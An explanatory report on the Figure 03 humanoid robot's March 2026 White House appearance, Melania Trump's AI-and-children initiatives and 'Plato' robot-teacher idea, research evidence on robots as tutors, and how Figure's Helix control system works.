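# The Figure 03 humanoid robot at the White House, March 2026, and Melania Trump's proposal for robot teachers

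## Melania Trump's work on AI and children before the summit

On March 25, 2026, a humanoid robot called Figure 03 walked beside First Lady Melania Trump to the East Room of the White House, where she was hosting the spouses of other world leaders at a summit on children, education and technology. The robot gave a short greeting in English and ten other languages, then walked back the way it had come (Superville, 2026, *Melania Trump shares the spotlight with a robot*). In her speech afterward, Melania Trump asked her audience to imagine a humanoid teacher named "Plato" that would give each child personal lessons at home.

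By the time of the summit, Melania Trump had spent about a year speaking publicly about children and artificial intelligence (AI), sometimes describing AI as a danger to them and sometimes as a skill they would need.

### What a First Lady can do

A First Lady holds no elected office and draws no salary. Warren (2023), in *The Ongoing Evolution of the Position of First Lady*, notes that law and formal norms shape the role even less than they shape the presidency, so each First Lady largely defines it for herself. Since the mid-twentieth century, many have taken up a cause. Nancy Reagan campaigned against drugs, and Barbara Bush promoted literacy.

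The legal basis of the First Lady's office is a short clause in a 1978 law on White House staffing. It gives the President's spouse staff and services for helping the President carry out presidential duties. A budget official told Congress that the clause was "not a grant of additional authority" and that all staff and funds would come out of the President's own allotment (McLaughlin, *The Unofficial Federal Officer*, 2018). A First Lady therefore cannot make law, award a grant or order a school district to buy anything, but she can convene people and persuade them. Nancy Reagan once brought seventeen other first ladies together for a summit on drug prevention, which is probably the closest precedent for the 2026 meeting.

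McLaughlin warns that a First Lady who uses this kind of influence skillfully is "virtually unaccountable", since voters did not choose her and a President is unlikely to discipline his own wife.

### Figure AI, and some terms

Brett Adcock founded Figure AI, the Californian company that built the robot, in 2022. Demaitre (2025), in *Figure AI passes $1B with Series C funding toward humanoid robot development*, reported that the company was valued at $39 billion in September 2025, that its investors included the chipmaker NVIDIA, and that it planned to ship 100,000 robots over four years. That was still its latest valuation in December 2026, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026). Figure's announcement of Figure 03 describes a general-purpose robot for homes and commercial work. It advertises household chores such as laundry and dishes but does not mention teaching.

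A humanoid robot is shaped roughly like a person, with a head, two arms and usually two legs. Some humanoids move under their own software, while a person steers others remotely, which engineers call teleoperation. An audience watching a short demonstration often cannot tell the difference.

An AI tutor is software that teaches or coaches a student in conversation, on a screen or by voice. One example is Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini model. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports an eight-week trial of it in mathematics with 1,763 junior secondary students. A social robot is built to interact with people through speech, gaze and gesture rather than to do physical work. Figure 03 can hold a spoken conversation, but its makers designed it to handle objects, so it is not a social robot in this sense. "Plato" would combine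 an AI tutor with a humanoid body. Evidence about tutoring software therefore covers only part of the idea and doesn't show whether the body would add anything.

Trials of tutors usually report an effect size. This is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual students' scores spread around the average. Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers compare trials that used different tests. If the standard deviation on a mathematics test is 10 points and the tutored students average 2.6 points more than the others, the effect size is 2.6 / 10 = 0.26.

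If scores follow a normal distribution, a gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move the median student in the untutored group from the 50th percentile of that group to about the 60th. The What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews education research for the US government, calls this change in rank the improvement index. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), the technical report by Google's LearnLM team and its partner Fab AI, reports a gain of 0.258 standard deviations in the Sierra Leone trial. This figure is an average, and individual students may have gained much more or nothing.

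### From online safety to the AI Challenge

During her husband's first term, Melania Trump ran the Be Best campaign, which promoted children's well-being, kindness and safety online. Her work on AI grew out of the campaign's focus on online safety. In March 2025, in her first public appearance since returning as first lady, she lobbied House members on Capitol Hill for the TAKE IT DOWN Act, as PBS NewsHour (2025) reported. The bill, which the Senate had already approved, addressed the publication of intimate images without consent.

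President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on May 19, 2025. According to his summary in the American Presidency Project's transcript of the ceremony, *Remarks on Signing the Take It Down Act* (2025), anyone who intentionally distributes explicit images of a person without their consent faces up to three years in prison, and online platforms that refuse to remove the images promptly on request become liable. The law also covers deepfakes, which are AI-generated forgeries. The guests included Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager who had campaigned for the law after a peer made a deepfake of her.

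The First Lady's own remarks that day went well beyond intimate images. She called AI and social media "the digital candy for the next generation", addictive and engineered to affect children's cognitive development. She said that, unlike sugar, these technologies could be weaponized, shape beliefs and emotions, and "even be deadly". Her later speeches on AI are much more cheerful. Of everything she said before the summit, this warning is the hardest to reconcile with a machine that would talk to a child at home every day.

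Three days after the signing, she announced an audiobook of her 2024 memoir narrated by an artificial replica of her voice. ElevenLabs, a company that makes synthetic voices, built the replica "under my strict supervision", she said in a press statement. According to The Hill, the recording is seven hours long and sold for $25 on her website. Good Morning America's *Melania Trump releases audiobook of memoir created with artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes a post in which she wrote, "Let the future of publishing begin".

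The audiobook is compatible with the TAKE IT DOWN Act, although the timing looks odd. The act punishes people who publish a sexual likeness of someone else without consent, whereas Melania Trump had commissioned the audiobook's likeness of herself and was selling it. The audiobook also let her speak about AI as a satisfied user.

On August 26, 2025, she launched the Presidential AI Challenge, a government-sponsored contest that invites schoolchildren to work together on community problems with AI tools. In the launch video, she cited the audiobook and the TAKE IT DOWN Act as experiences through which she had "seen firsthand the promise of this powerful technology" (quoted in Superville, 2025). The White House's *First Lady Melania Trump Launches Nationwide Presidential AI Challenge* (2025) gives her economic argument that AI would drive every business sector within a few years and that America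 had to lead. The first contest ended with an award ceremony in June 2026, where the White House (2026) honored projects including a low-cost navigation aid for visually impaired people.

### "The robots are here"

The Challenge was part of a wider federal program. In April 2025 the President had signed an executive order on AI education for young Americans and set up a task force to carry it out. The First Lady hosted the task force's second meeting in the East Room on September 4. Cabinet secretaries and the chief executives of Google, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI attended. By then companies and other organizations had made more than 135 pledges to support AI education, according to the White House's *First Lady Melania Trump Hosts a Meeting* (2025).

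Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, chaired the task force, as Independent Women (2025) points out, although Axios' *Melania on AI in education* (2025) describes Melania Trump as chairing the meeting. In Rev's transcript, *Task Force on A.I. Education*, Kratsios thanks her for her "support and advice". Education Secretary Linda McMahon, whose department controlled the money, reported at the meeting that it had told schools and other grant holders they could spend federal education funds on AI tools. She said future applications that used AI would receive stronger consideration, and perhaps bonus points.

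The First Lady's speech is now known mainly for two sentences: "The robots are here. Our future is no longer science fiction." In the prepared text from the White House (2025), they follow a list of technologies that private investment had produced, including self-driving cars, surgical robots, military drones and "first-generation humanoids". They lead into a passage on economic growth and have little to do with schools. She then asked the executives to concentrate on energy and infrastructure, national security, and talent. She discussed children mostly as the future workforce. Her reference to humanoids was general, since Figure AI did not unveil Figure 03 until five weeks later, on October 9, according to TechRadar's *Figure 03 might be the home robot that changes everything*.

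Melania Trump told the meeting that AI was at a "primitive stage" and that adults should treat it as they would their own children, "empowering, but with watchful guidance". Axios noted that nobody there discussed children's safety or mental health, despite recent reports of teenagers who died by suicide after engaging with AI chatbots. Klein, in *Melania Trump reemerges to highlight responsible AI*, took the speech to signal that the First Lady wanted to extend Be Best to the responsible stewardship of AI, but noted that she had yet to set out substantive new goals for the campaign. Axios's objection seems to carry more weight than Klein's reading, because she proposed no measures to provide that guidance. Still, Klein counted only eight appearances by her at official White House events since the inauguration, and her decision to give one of them to AI education suggests that the subject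 mattered to her.

### A coalition of leaders' spouses

On September 23, 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly in New York, she launched Fostering the Future Together, the coalition that later hosted the robot. It is separate from Fostering the Future, her earlier scholarship program for young Americans who have been in foster care, according to Foster Love's *First Lady Melania Trump Launches Global Initiative for Foster Youth*.

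Membership is for the spouses of heads of government, or equivalent representatives. The White House's *First Lady Melania Trump Launches a Global Coalition for Children* (2025) lists the initial objectives, which include exchanging ideas on the advantages and risks of AI. Another objective, set six months before a robot walked into the coalition's first meeting, is to work with private companies to provide access to education technology, "including artificial intelligence, robotics, and blockchain".

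Her speech at the launch again combined enthusiasm with worry. Fox News' *Melania Trump unveils global effort to safeguard children in the digital era* presented it chiefly as a warning about children's safety. The Washington Examiner's *Melania Trump launches international children's organization* quotes her as arguing that technology was evolving "at a pace that exceeds lawmaking" and that leaders therefore had to find "simple solutions" to protect children's ingenuity. Four months earlier she had stood beside the President as he signed a law she had lobbied for, but at the UN she was turning to voluntary action.

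According to the White House's *Fostering the Future Together* page, a spouse joins the coalition by publicly promising specific steps in her or his own country to give children, parents and educators access to advanced technology and to protect young people online. Joining is free, and large technology companies have agreed to offer participating countries their tools free or at very low cost. Most members have no more formal power over schools than Melania Trump, so the page asks them to work with their national governments. The companies gain an introduction to those governments. South Korea joined on October 30, 2025, through a technology agreement with the United States, which the White House's *The Republic of Korea Joins First Lady Melania Trump's Fostering the Future* (2025) called the first of its kind for the coalition.

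The page also lists policies that members might adopt, including national digital literacy programs, ways for children to report online harm, and AI tutoring tools "that support teachers and educators". Those tools would assist a human teacher, so a humanoid that teaches a child at home is a considerably bolder idea.

### The January 2026 remarks

In January 2026 Melania Trump spoke to children in an online event with the video-call company Zoom that reached thousands of schools. The full text is in the White House's *First Lady Melania Trump Inspires America's Children to be Curious*. Much of the speech encourages children to pursue their ideas. She said that a girl who dreams of designing clothes, or a boy with an idea for an animated superhero series, could now begin at home with AI. She told them that curiosity would open doors from now on, as memorization had in the past. She said the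 important skill was asking good questions, seeing why they mattered and being able to "think beyond the first answer".

She then said children should use AI "as a tool", never "as a quick solution", and should not let it replace their own intelligence. She summarized this rule as "never surrender your thinking to AI". She also said that AI could generate images and information, but "only humans can generate meaning and purpose".

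Early in March, Melania Trump became the first sitting First Lady to preside over a meeting of the UN Security Council. The meeting was on technology, education and peace, and she urged the Council's members to raise children above ideology "through access to wisdom" (White House, 2026). She again spoke about access at the summit on March 25, saying that literature, science, philosophy and other subjects were now available instantly "in the comfort of your home" (Fox News, *Melania Trump welcomes humanoid robot to White House for historic AI summit*).

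A person could hold both positions. A machine tutor that asked a child for reasons and withheld the answer until the child had tried would exercise the thinking that Melania Trump had asked children in January not to surrender, while one that supplied answers on request would be the quick solution she had warned them about. In the January speech, however, the child was to choose the question and lead with their own ideas, and AI was to carry them out. A humanoid teacher would presumably choose much of the lesson itself, so children who had been told to treat AI as a tool would be taking instruction from it.

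## What studies of robots as teachers had found

An AI tutor can run on an ordinary tablet, so the case for building one into a robot depends on whether children learn more from a robot than from the same lesson on a screen. Researchers had been testing this for more than a decade before the summit. On average, children learned slightly more from the robot, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, but one of the largest and most careful studies with young children found no advantage.

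### Early classroom robots

Educators have used robots since the 1970s, mainly for students to build and program. Using robots to teach is a newer idea. In a 2021 OECD chapter reviewing the field, the roboticists Belpaeme and Tanaka describe how researchers have used robots to tutor one child, assist a teacher in front of a class, or play a fellow learner whom the child has to help.

The early teaching robots were small. *The Child Factor in Child-Robot Interaction* (2024), a survey, lists a 2007 project in which a dozen American toddlers played with Sony's little humanoid QRIO over 45 sessions while a person secretly controlled it. NAO, a humanoid just under 60 centimeters tall, later became common.

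In an early classroom trial in Iran, a small humanoid nicknamed Nima helped teach English to girls aged 12 and 13. According to Belpaeme and Tanaka, 30 students had a teacher and the robot for five weeks, while 16 had only a teacher. The robot group's average vocabulary score rose from 13.45 to 39.76, while the other group finished at 30.50. The robot group also enjoyed the subject more. The trial suggests that a robot can usefully add to a lesson, but a teacher with a good tablet program might have achieved the same.

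In 2018 Belpaeme and others reviewed such experiments in *Science Robotics* and found an average effect on learning of 0.70 standard deviations. The OECD chapter gives averages of 0.79 for human tutors and 0.76 for the better kind of tutoring software in certain subjects, both measured against ordinary class teaching. The studies behind these averages used different comparison groups, so the averages can't be used to rank the methods, but they give no sign that the robots were more effective than software without a body.

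### A robot in the room and a robot on video

A physical body may help a robot teach. Belpaeme and Tanaka argue that people pay more attention to a robot that is physically present, comply with it more readily and stay motivated for longer. Belpaeme told Science News, "If kids enjoy learning, they're going to learn more". *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots*, a 2019 review, finds that a body helps with tasks that depend on a relationship, such as keeping someone company at home.

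*The Physical Presence of a Robot Tutor Increases Cognitive Learning Gains* (Leyzberg, Spaulding and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which 100 adults, most of them Yale students, tried to solve nonograms. These are grid puzzles where numbers beside each row and column show how many consecutive boxes to shade. Each participant attempted four puzzles and had up to 15 minutes for each. The fourth was the first one turned on its side, so the researchers could measure improvement on a puzzle of equal difficulty.

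In three of the five groups, a program worked out which skills each person lacked and interrupted each puzzle three times with a short recorded lesson. One of these groups received the lessons from Keepon, a small yellow robot shaped like a snowman. Another watched Keepon on video, and the third heard only the voice. The fourth group had the physical robot but received randomly chosen lessons, and the fifth had no lessons.

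On the final puzzle, people with the robot took 7.6 minutes on average, compared with 8.7 for the video group, 9.1 for the voice group and 11.6 for the group without lessons. The robot's lead over the video was about 0.4 standard deviations. The paper reports this lead as statistically significant, but a standard t-test on its published averages and spreads gives a value of about 1.2, below the usual threshold of about 2. The improvement between the first and last puzzles gives firmer support, at 5.8 minutes with the robot and 3.9 with the video.

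The group with random lessons needed 10.3 minutes, although it had the same physical robot. People who got well-chosen lessons from a disembodied voice did better than those who got random lessons from the robot, so in this experiment the choice of lesson seems to have mattered at least as much as the robot's body. Leyzberg and colleagues acknowledge that people may have paid attention to Keepon simply because robots are unusual.

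Ackermann, Henke and colleagues ran a comparable test with 56 students, with an average age of almost 18, who all used a tutoring program called Betty's Brain. Some saw its characters only on the screen, while others also had physical robots. The robots' presence was not significantly related to the students' performance, although an effect of 0.2 could easily go undetected with so few students.

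### Seven English lessons in Dutch schools

The most informative study for a proposal about children came from a European project called L2TOR. In *Second Language Tutoring Using Social Robots*, Vogt and colleagues (2019) taught English words to Dutch-speaking children in nine primary schools, with an average age of five years and eight months. The researchers preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and methods before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterward. The study had 194 children according to the published abstract and 192 according to a manuscript version, which is the source of the detailed figures below.

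Each child who received lessons had seven one-on-one lessons, usually lasting 16 to 19 minutes. The first six introduced 34 words for numbers, sizes, positions and movements, and the seventh reviewed them. The child sat on the floor in front of a tablet with a NAO robot crouching to one side. In the first lesson, for example, the robot asked the child to put a monkey in its cage on the screen. A recorded English speaker then said "one monkey", and the robot asked the child to repeat the word "one".

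Vogt and colleagues divided the children into four groups. Two groups had the robot and the tablet. In one, NAO acted out each English word with a gesture, such as swinging its arms for "running", and in the other it did little more than point. A third group had the tablet alone, with the same spoken instructions and feedback. For this group, the researchers hid the robot in a large bag so they could run identical software, and none of the children appeared to notice. The control group had no English lessons but danced with the robot in three short sessions, so that these children had met it too.

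The table gives the average number of English words, out of 34, that the children could translate into Dutch.

| Group | Children | Before the lessons | Two to five weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot with gestures for each word, plus tablet | 53 | 3.38 | 8.15 |
| Robot without those gestures, plus tablet | 54 | 3.59 | 8.02 |
| Tablet only | 53 | 3.91 | 8.42 |
| No English lessons | 32 | 2.81 | 4.34 |

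All three taught groups did better than the control group and did not differ significantly from one another. The pattern was the same on an easier test, in which the child picked the right picture. The taught groups scored about 30 out of 54 and the control group 26, compared with 18 expected from guessing.

The size of the effect also depends heavily on the comparison. On the later translation test, the robot with gestures had an effect of about 0.9 standard deviations compared with no lessons, but about -0.06 compared with the tablet. A study that made only the first comparison could have accurately reported a large benefit from robot tutoring.

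Vogt and colleagues suggest some reasons why the robot's body might have added so little. The children focused mostly on the tablet, where the game took place, and the robot may have distracted them from it. NAO's gestures were also clumsy. It has three fingers on each hand and can only move them together, so it showed "two" by turning the back of its hand to the child. The study gives strong evidence that a robot sitting beside a tablet adds little to the tablet, but weaker evidence about a robot that could teach without one.

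### The average across many studies

Two days before the summit, de Winter, Dodou and colleagues (2026) published *Social robots*, a meta-analysis (statistical summary) of 146 studies of robots that taught cognitive skills. The 78 studies that had a control group included 4,819 participants in total.

The robots had an average effect of 0.75 compared with no training, and 0.20 compared with a tablet, a laptop or an on-screen character. An effect of 0.20 is roughly enough to lift the median student to the 58th percentile.

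The average of 0.20 is the best available estimate of what a body adds, but it is probably too high. De Winter and colleagues point out that in three of the four studies where robots most clearly beat screens, the robot also offered more than the screen did, such as a question-and-answer module or extra activities, so those comparisons mix the effect of a body with the effect of a better lesson. The paper's test statistics imply that 26 comparisons went into the average, and each counted equally, so leaving out the three would reduce it to about 0.12. In *Supplementary data for the paper Social robots in education* (2024), the researchers advise varying only one thing at a time.

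Selective reporting may inflate the figure further. De Winter and colleagues had a language model rate how positively each paper described its robot, and the more positive papers tended to report larger effects. This is weak evidence on its own, since researchers who get good results have reason to describe their robots positively. The difference between regions is stronger evidence. Studies from Europe averaged an effect of 0.17 and studies from elsewhere 0.53, and the gap remained after the analysis allowed for the type of control group.

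Other summaries have reported much larger effects. *Effects of Robot-Assisted Language Learning on English-as-a-Foreign-Language Skill Development* (2024) reports an overall effect of 0.69 among 1,791 learners. De Winter and colleagues fault earlier meta-analyses for pooling different kinds of control group and sometimes including results with no comparison group without a robot. Such averages are of little help to a parent choosing between a robot and a tablet.

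Compared with human teachers, the average effect was 0.88 where a robot worked alongside a teacher and -0.06 where it taught without one. De Winter and colleagues conclude that robots used as replacements are "ineffective", which is misleading, because a difference near zero means that students learned about as much from the robot as from the person. They did so mostly in narrow exercises, and De Winter and colleagues note that the robots of the time often could not answer spontaneous questions or handle unforeseen events. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a robot could take over a child's education for a year. The 0.88 is also weak evidence about whether having a physical body helps, because the robot was an extra resource and a screen might have been useful too.

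*The use of social robots in classrooms* (2021) looked only at field studies in classrooms and found 23 from 2000 to 2020. These studies did not show that robots were more effective than human teachers or other technology.

### Novelty, speech and human operators

Children tend to be excited by a robot at first and then lose interest, which researchers call the novelty effect. Vogt and colleagues describe an earlier two-week school trial in which most children stopped caring about the robot, perhaps partly because they had trouble understanding it. Many studies are too short to detect this decline. According to EdCentral's summary of a review by Wang and Cheung, the 59 studies reviewed typically involved fewer than 80 students learning English vocabulary in a single session.

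Novelty may not always inflate a robot's results, because an unfamiliar machine can also distract a child from the lesson. One earlier meta-analysis, cited by de Winter and colleagues, found larger effects in programs of one to four weeks than in shorter ones. Still, results from a few weeks are a poor guide to how well a robot would teach a child who used it at home every day for years.

In a pilot for the Dutch study, the robot had trouble detecting young children's speech. It sometimes praised children for repeating a word they had not said, and sometimes kept waiting after a child had whispered the answer. Vogt and colleagues therefore had a researcher sit behind the child and press a control whenever the child spoke. The robot then gave positive feedback whatever the child had said, so it could not correct pronunciation.

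In many other experiments, a person controlled much more of the robot's behavior. Researchers call this the Wizard-of-Oz method, a form of teleoperation in which the participant usually believes the robot is acting by itself. The method is a reasonable way to study how children react to a capable robot, but a family that bought the robot would not have a person operating it. De Winter and colleagues included such studies in their averages.

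### Robots that run on language models

In 2021 Belpaeme and Tanaka wrote that open conversation between a person and a robot was technically impossible, and that teaching based on it would probably take decades to mature. Within a few years, large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, made such conversation possible. The meta-analysis by de Winter and colleagues does not cover most robots that use these models, because its last literature search was in September 2024.

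The newer projects mainly test whether such a robot works. *A Humanoid Social Robot as a Teaching Assistant in the Classroom* (2025) describes a humanoid connected to OpenAI's GPT and tried in an ordinary school classroom. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Robot-Assisted Learning of Morphological Structures* (2025) describes a robot that plays a word-guessing game with three preschoolers who have language difficulties. Its speech recognition still failed on badly pronounced words, but the language model could often infer from context what a child had meant. This was an improvement on the Dutch robot, which needed a person to tell it that a child had spoken.

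The closest of these projects to a robot teacher at home is ELLA, a storytelling robot for children aged four to six. In *ELLA*, Antony, Cao and colleagues (2026) placed it with ten children for eight days. Parents picked four words for the robot to teach, and it made up stories around them to suit the child's interests, telling up to four a day. Each session lasted five or six minutes. With only ten children, the study could show how families use such a robot but was far too small to measure a slight advantage over a screen.

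*Teachy Mini* (2026), a study in higher education, compared two groups that used the same robot and language model and differed only in how much knowledge the robot could draw on. The researchers ran a single session and did not aim to establish that the robot was effective. *You've got a friend in me* (2026) presents a tabletop robot that helps newly arrived immigrant children practice English. Its designers kept human tutors in charge of the teaching and had not yet tested the robot with children.

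A larger classroom study did report better learning with a robot, although this robot did not use a language model to teach. In *Robots and Children that Learn Together*, Tarakli, Vinanzi and colleagues (2025) worked with 58 British primary school pupils learning French. Some practiced alone on a tablet. The others taught a small humanoid called JD, which guessed at random at first, then adjusted its choices as the child marked each answer right or wrong. The children who taught the robot retained more, especially in grammar, and those who had known least beforehand gained most.

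However, the two groups did different things. Explaining or judging an answer makes a child think about it, and a child could also teach a character on a screen, so the study is stronger evidence for learning by teaching than for robots. The child also led the activity, which most proposals for a robot tutor would have the robot do.

None of these projects compared a robot with a tablet running the same language model. That is now the important comparison, because a robot that can hold a conversation is a better tutor than the scripted NAO, but the tablet can hold the same conversation. The small advantage that older studies found for robots over screens may change. It could grow if conversation lets a robot make better use of gaze and gesture, or shrink if conversation makes the screen good enough that a body adds less.

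### The size of the robots

No study described here used a full-size walking humanoid. Keepon is about 15 centimeters tall. NAO can walk, but it crouched throughout the Dutch lessons. Pepper, one of the larger robots in *The Child Factor in Child-Robot Interaction*, is about as tall as a young child and moves on wheels.

Belpaeme and Tanaka report that a robot's appearance seems to have little influence on learning, and that toy-like robots such as Keepon have matched more expensive humanoids. They suggest that a small robot may suit young children, while one addressing a lecture hall might need to be taller to have authority. No study has tested how a child would learn from an adult-sized robot over months at home.

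The strongest argument for a humanoid is probably that it could teach physical skills, for which Belpaeme and Tanaka think robot tutoring is especially well suited. A robot with good hands could show a child in person how to hold a pencil or set up a science experiment, while a tablet can only show a video. Hands would be much less useful for teaching literature and philosophy, two of the subjects Melania Trump named at the summit.

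## How Figure 03 works

Figure 03 has five-fingered hands and a body about the size of an adult's, though its reported size varies by source. Its maker, Figure AI, trained the robot's software to do housework. Almost all public information about how the robot works, including its specifications, comes from the company. At the launch in October 2025, The Decoder's *Figure AI claims its Figure 03 robot can wash dishes, clean floors* noted that every demonstration had come from Figure AI and that there were no independent benchmarks.

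### The body

Figure's website lists the robot at 5 feet 8 inches (1.73 meters) and 61 kilograms, while The Decoder gave 1.68 meters and 60 kilograms. The company has also claimed that Figure 03 has 9% less mass than its predecessor, Figure 02. TIME's *A Hard-Working Humanoid Bot* put Figure 02 at nearly 155 pounds (70 kilograms), which would make the new robot about 64 kilograms. These small differences may come from rounding or design changes. By any of these measurements, Figure 03 is far larger than the NAO robots that taught English in Dutch schools.

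The website also lists a payload of 20 kilograms and a speed of 1.2 meters per second, an unhurried walking pace. The battery in the torso stores 2.3 kilowatt-hours, enough for five hours of work according to Figure's *F.03 Battery Development*. That works out to an average of 460 watts for the motors, sensors and computers combined. To recharge, the robot steps onto a stand that sends 2 kilowatts wirelessly to coils in its feet. A full charge would take at least about 70 minutes.

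Many of the changes from Figure 02 concern the robot's senses. Figure claims that the new cameras have twice the frame rate, a 60% wider field of view, and a quarter of the latency, which is the delay before an image reaches the software. A shorter delay lets a robot that guides its hand by sight correct mistakes sooner. The company published these numbers only as comparisons with its own earlier model, so readers can't use them to rank the cameras against a competitor's.

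Each palm contains another camera, which keeps an object in sight when the robot reaches into a cabinet and the cabinet or its own arm blocks the view from its head. Touch sensors in the fingertips register a force of three grams, about the weight of a paperclip. Figure says this lets the software detect a slipping object before it falls. The company developed the sensors itself after deciding those on the market were not durable enough for real use.

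For home use, Figure AI put foam at the points where the robot could pinch someone and covered the robot in soft textiles, which an owner can remove without tools and wash. The robot weighs 61 kilograms, and the padding does not prevent it from falling over.

For spoken conversation, the engineers doubled the size of Figure 02's speaker, made it nearly four times as powerful, and moved the microphone to pick up speech more clearly. The robot can also send data wirelessly at 10 gigabits per second, and the company wants its whole fleet to upload terabytes of training data this way. One terabyte would take a little over 13 minutes at full speed. In a family's house, the data would presumably include images of the rooms and the people in them, which raises a privacy question.

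### Vision-language-action models

Most industrial robots still follow a script or a remote operator, according to *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey of robot capabilities by Rivière and Denain (2026) for the research group Epoch AI. A script suits a welding arm that works on thousands of identical car frames, but it would fail in a kitchen, where the bowls are rarely in the same place twice.

Figure 03 runs Helix, Figure AI's own control software. Helix is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and plain-language instructions into movements. Developers usually start with a vision-language model, which has already learned from internet data how words relate to pictures, and train it on examples of robots moving. The robot can then use some of what the model learned from the internet data. For example, when the company's engineers told a robot to "pick up the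 desert item", it picked up a toy cactus.

Rivière and Denain list Google DeepMind and the company Physical Intelligence among the other developers of these models. Rival approaches include models that derive movements from generated video and models that learn mostly in simulation. All these approaches rely on broad early training, but developers still add task-specific training for the hardest tasks.

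A large vision-language model can recognize many objects but processes each image too slowly to control a moving hand. *Helix*, Figure's February 2025 announcement of the system's original version, describes a solution that uses two networks. System 2, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers inside the network), updates its output seven to nine times a second. System 1 has only 80 million parameters and issues movement commands 200 times a second.

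System 2 passes its result to System 1 as a vector, a list of numbers that represents the current goal. System 1 combines the vector with its own, more recent camera images. The engineers trained the two networks together. Whenever the computed movement differed from the training example, the training procedure adjusted both System 1 and, through the vector, System 2. System 2 so learned to produce vectors that System 1 could use, though the individual numbers may not mean anything to a person.

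The training examples came from about 500 hours of teleoperation. The recordings had no written instructions, so another AI model generated an instruction for each clip that would have led to the movement shown. Teleoperation in training is compatible with the company's claim that its robots act on their own in demonstrations, because the operator provides examples beforehand and the trained network then runs on computers inside the robot without an operator.

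The original Helix controlled only the upper body. In September 2025, Figure's *Project Go-Big* added navigation in response to spoken commands such as "Walk to the kitchen table". The company trained Helix to do this using first-person video that people recorded while moving around real homes, with no robot demonstrations. The network learned to output a speed and direction for the whole robot, but it did not yet control the individual leg joints.

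### The three layers of Helix 02

Helix 02, which the company announced in January 2026, was the newest major version at the time of the summit. It extends the network's control to the legs and adds a third layer, System 0, beneath the other two.

Walking and handling objects are hard to combine because each disturbs the other. Lifting a stack of plates shifts the robot's balance, and taking a step changes what its hands can reach. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* contrasts the new system with older robots that walk, stop, steady themselves, reach, grasp and then walk again, using a separate program for each stage.

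| Layer | What it takes in | What it puts out | Updates per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 2 | Images of the scene and instructions in words | A goal, as a vector | 7 to 9 in the original Helix; described only as slow in Helix 02 |
| System 1 | The goal, head and palm cameras, fingertip sensors, and the position of the robot's own body | A target for every joint, from the legs to the fingers | 200 |
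| System 0 | The joint targets, the state of every joint and the motion of the body | Commands to the motors | 1,000 |

System 0 is a small network of 10 million parameters that keeps the robot balanced while it carries out System 1's targets. Engineers first converted more than 1,000 hours of recorded human motion to fit the robot's joints. The network then trained to reproduce those motions in simulation through reinforcement learning, in which a program scores each attempt and adjusts the network toward higher scores. Because the network learned by copying people, the engineers did not have to design a separate scoring rule for each movement, such as walking or crouching.

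The engineers trained the network in more than 200,000 simulated environments running in parallel. They randomized the conditions across them, which usually means varying things like friction and weight. A network that works under many slightly inaccurate versions of physics is more likely to work in the real world. Figure says that System 0 replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code and transfers directly from the simulation to real robots.

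One of the company's sample instructions is "Walk to the dishwasher and open it". System 2 receives the sentence along with images of the kitchen. It matches the word "dishwasher" to the appliance and produces a vector that represents the goal of reaching it. It does not plan footsteps or coordinate the arms and legs.

Every five milliseconds, System 1 combines this vector with the latest readings from every sensor and computes a target for each joint. While the dishwasher is across the room, these targets make the robot walk. Once the door is within reach, they move a hand toward it. When the hand blocks the head cameras' view of the part it is gripping, the palm camera and fingertips supply information that the head cameras no longer can.

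System 0 turns each set of targets into motor commands, adjusting them five times before the next set arrives. As the door comes down, its weight pulls on the arm and shifts the robot's balance. System 0 changes the forces at the joints to keep the robot upright and its hand on course. System 2 then receives new images of the open door and can move on to the next goal, such as taking out the cups.

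If System 2 still updates about eight times a second, a robot walking at 1.2 meters per second travels 15 centimeters between updates. It travels 6 millimeters between System 1 updates and about 1 millimeter between System 0 updates. A robot that corrected its balance only every 15 centimeters would probably fall, so the company uses a small, fast network for balance and a large, slow one for language.

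### The dishwasher demonstration

Figure's main evidence for Helix 02 is a four-minute video made in a full-sized kitchen. The robot walks to a dishwasher, unloads it, carries the dishes across the room and stacks them in cabinets. It then reloads and starts the dishwasher. With its hands full, it closes a drawer with its hip and lifts the dishwasher door with its foot. Figure counts 61 actions and says that nobody intervened or reset anything. The company believes this was the longest and most complex task that a humanoid had completed autonomously.

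The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* called the video a notable improvement on earlier demonstrations, provided the robot really had no help. It also pointed out that Figure AI gave no error rate and did not disclose how many attempts the footage took. It added that the dishes were plastic and that it was unclear how the robot would manage in a kitchen with a different layout.

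The missing error rate matters because the task has so many steps. If one failed action ruined the whole run, and the robot got each action right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete all 61 actions in about 54% of its attempts (0.99^61). With 99.9% success on each action it would finish about 94% of the time, and with 95% only about 4%. This calculation is too pessimistic, because Figure reports that the robot recovered from errors along the way. Still, one successful video is compatible with any of these rates, and a robot that finishes the dishes half the time would be much less useful to a family than one that nearly always does.

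Other developers have disclosed more about how well their robots perform. Physical Intelligence reported a success rate of 83% for its π0.5 model in conditions similar to its training. According to Rivière and Denain, the company's robots succeeded 95% of the time when folding T-shirts and shorts, and 75% of the time with harder items such as jeans. These success rates are more useful than a flawless video to anyone deciding whether to trust the robot.

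Rivière and Denain, writing two weeks after the Helix 02 announcement, considered Figure AI's dishwasher demonstration the most complete by any company. They estimated that the robot was roughly 40% slower than a person and noted that it handled glasses, bowls and plates but not forks or knives. They had seen no evidence that it could work in a new kitchen. They placed kitchen cleaning as a whole on the second-lowest step of their five-step scale from early research to commercial use, because no robot had shown all the parts of the job together. *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) describes Helix 2.5, with which the company later turned to unfamiliar homes.

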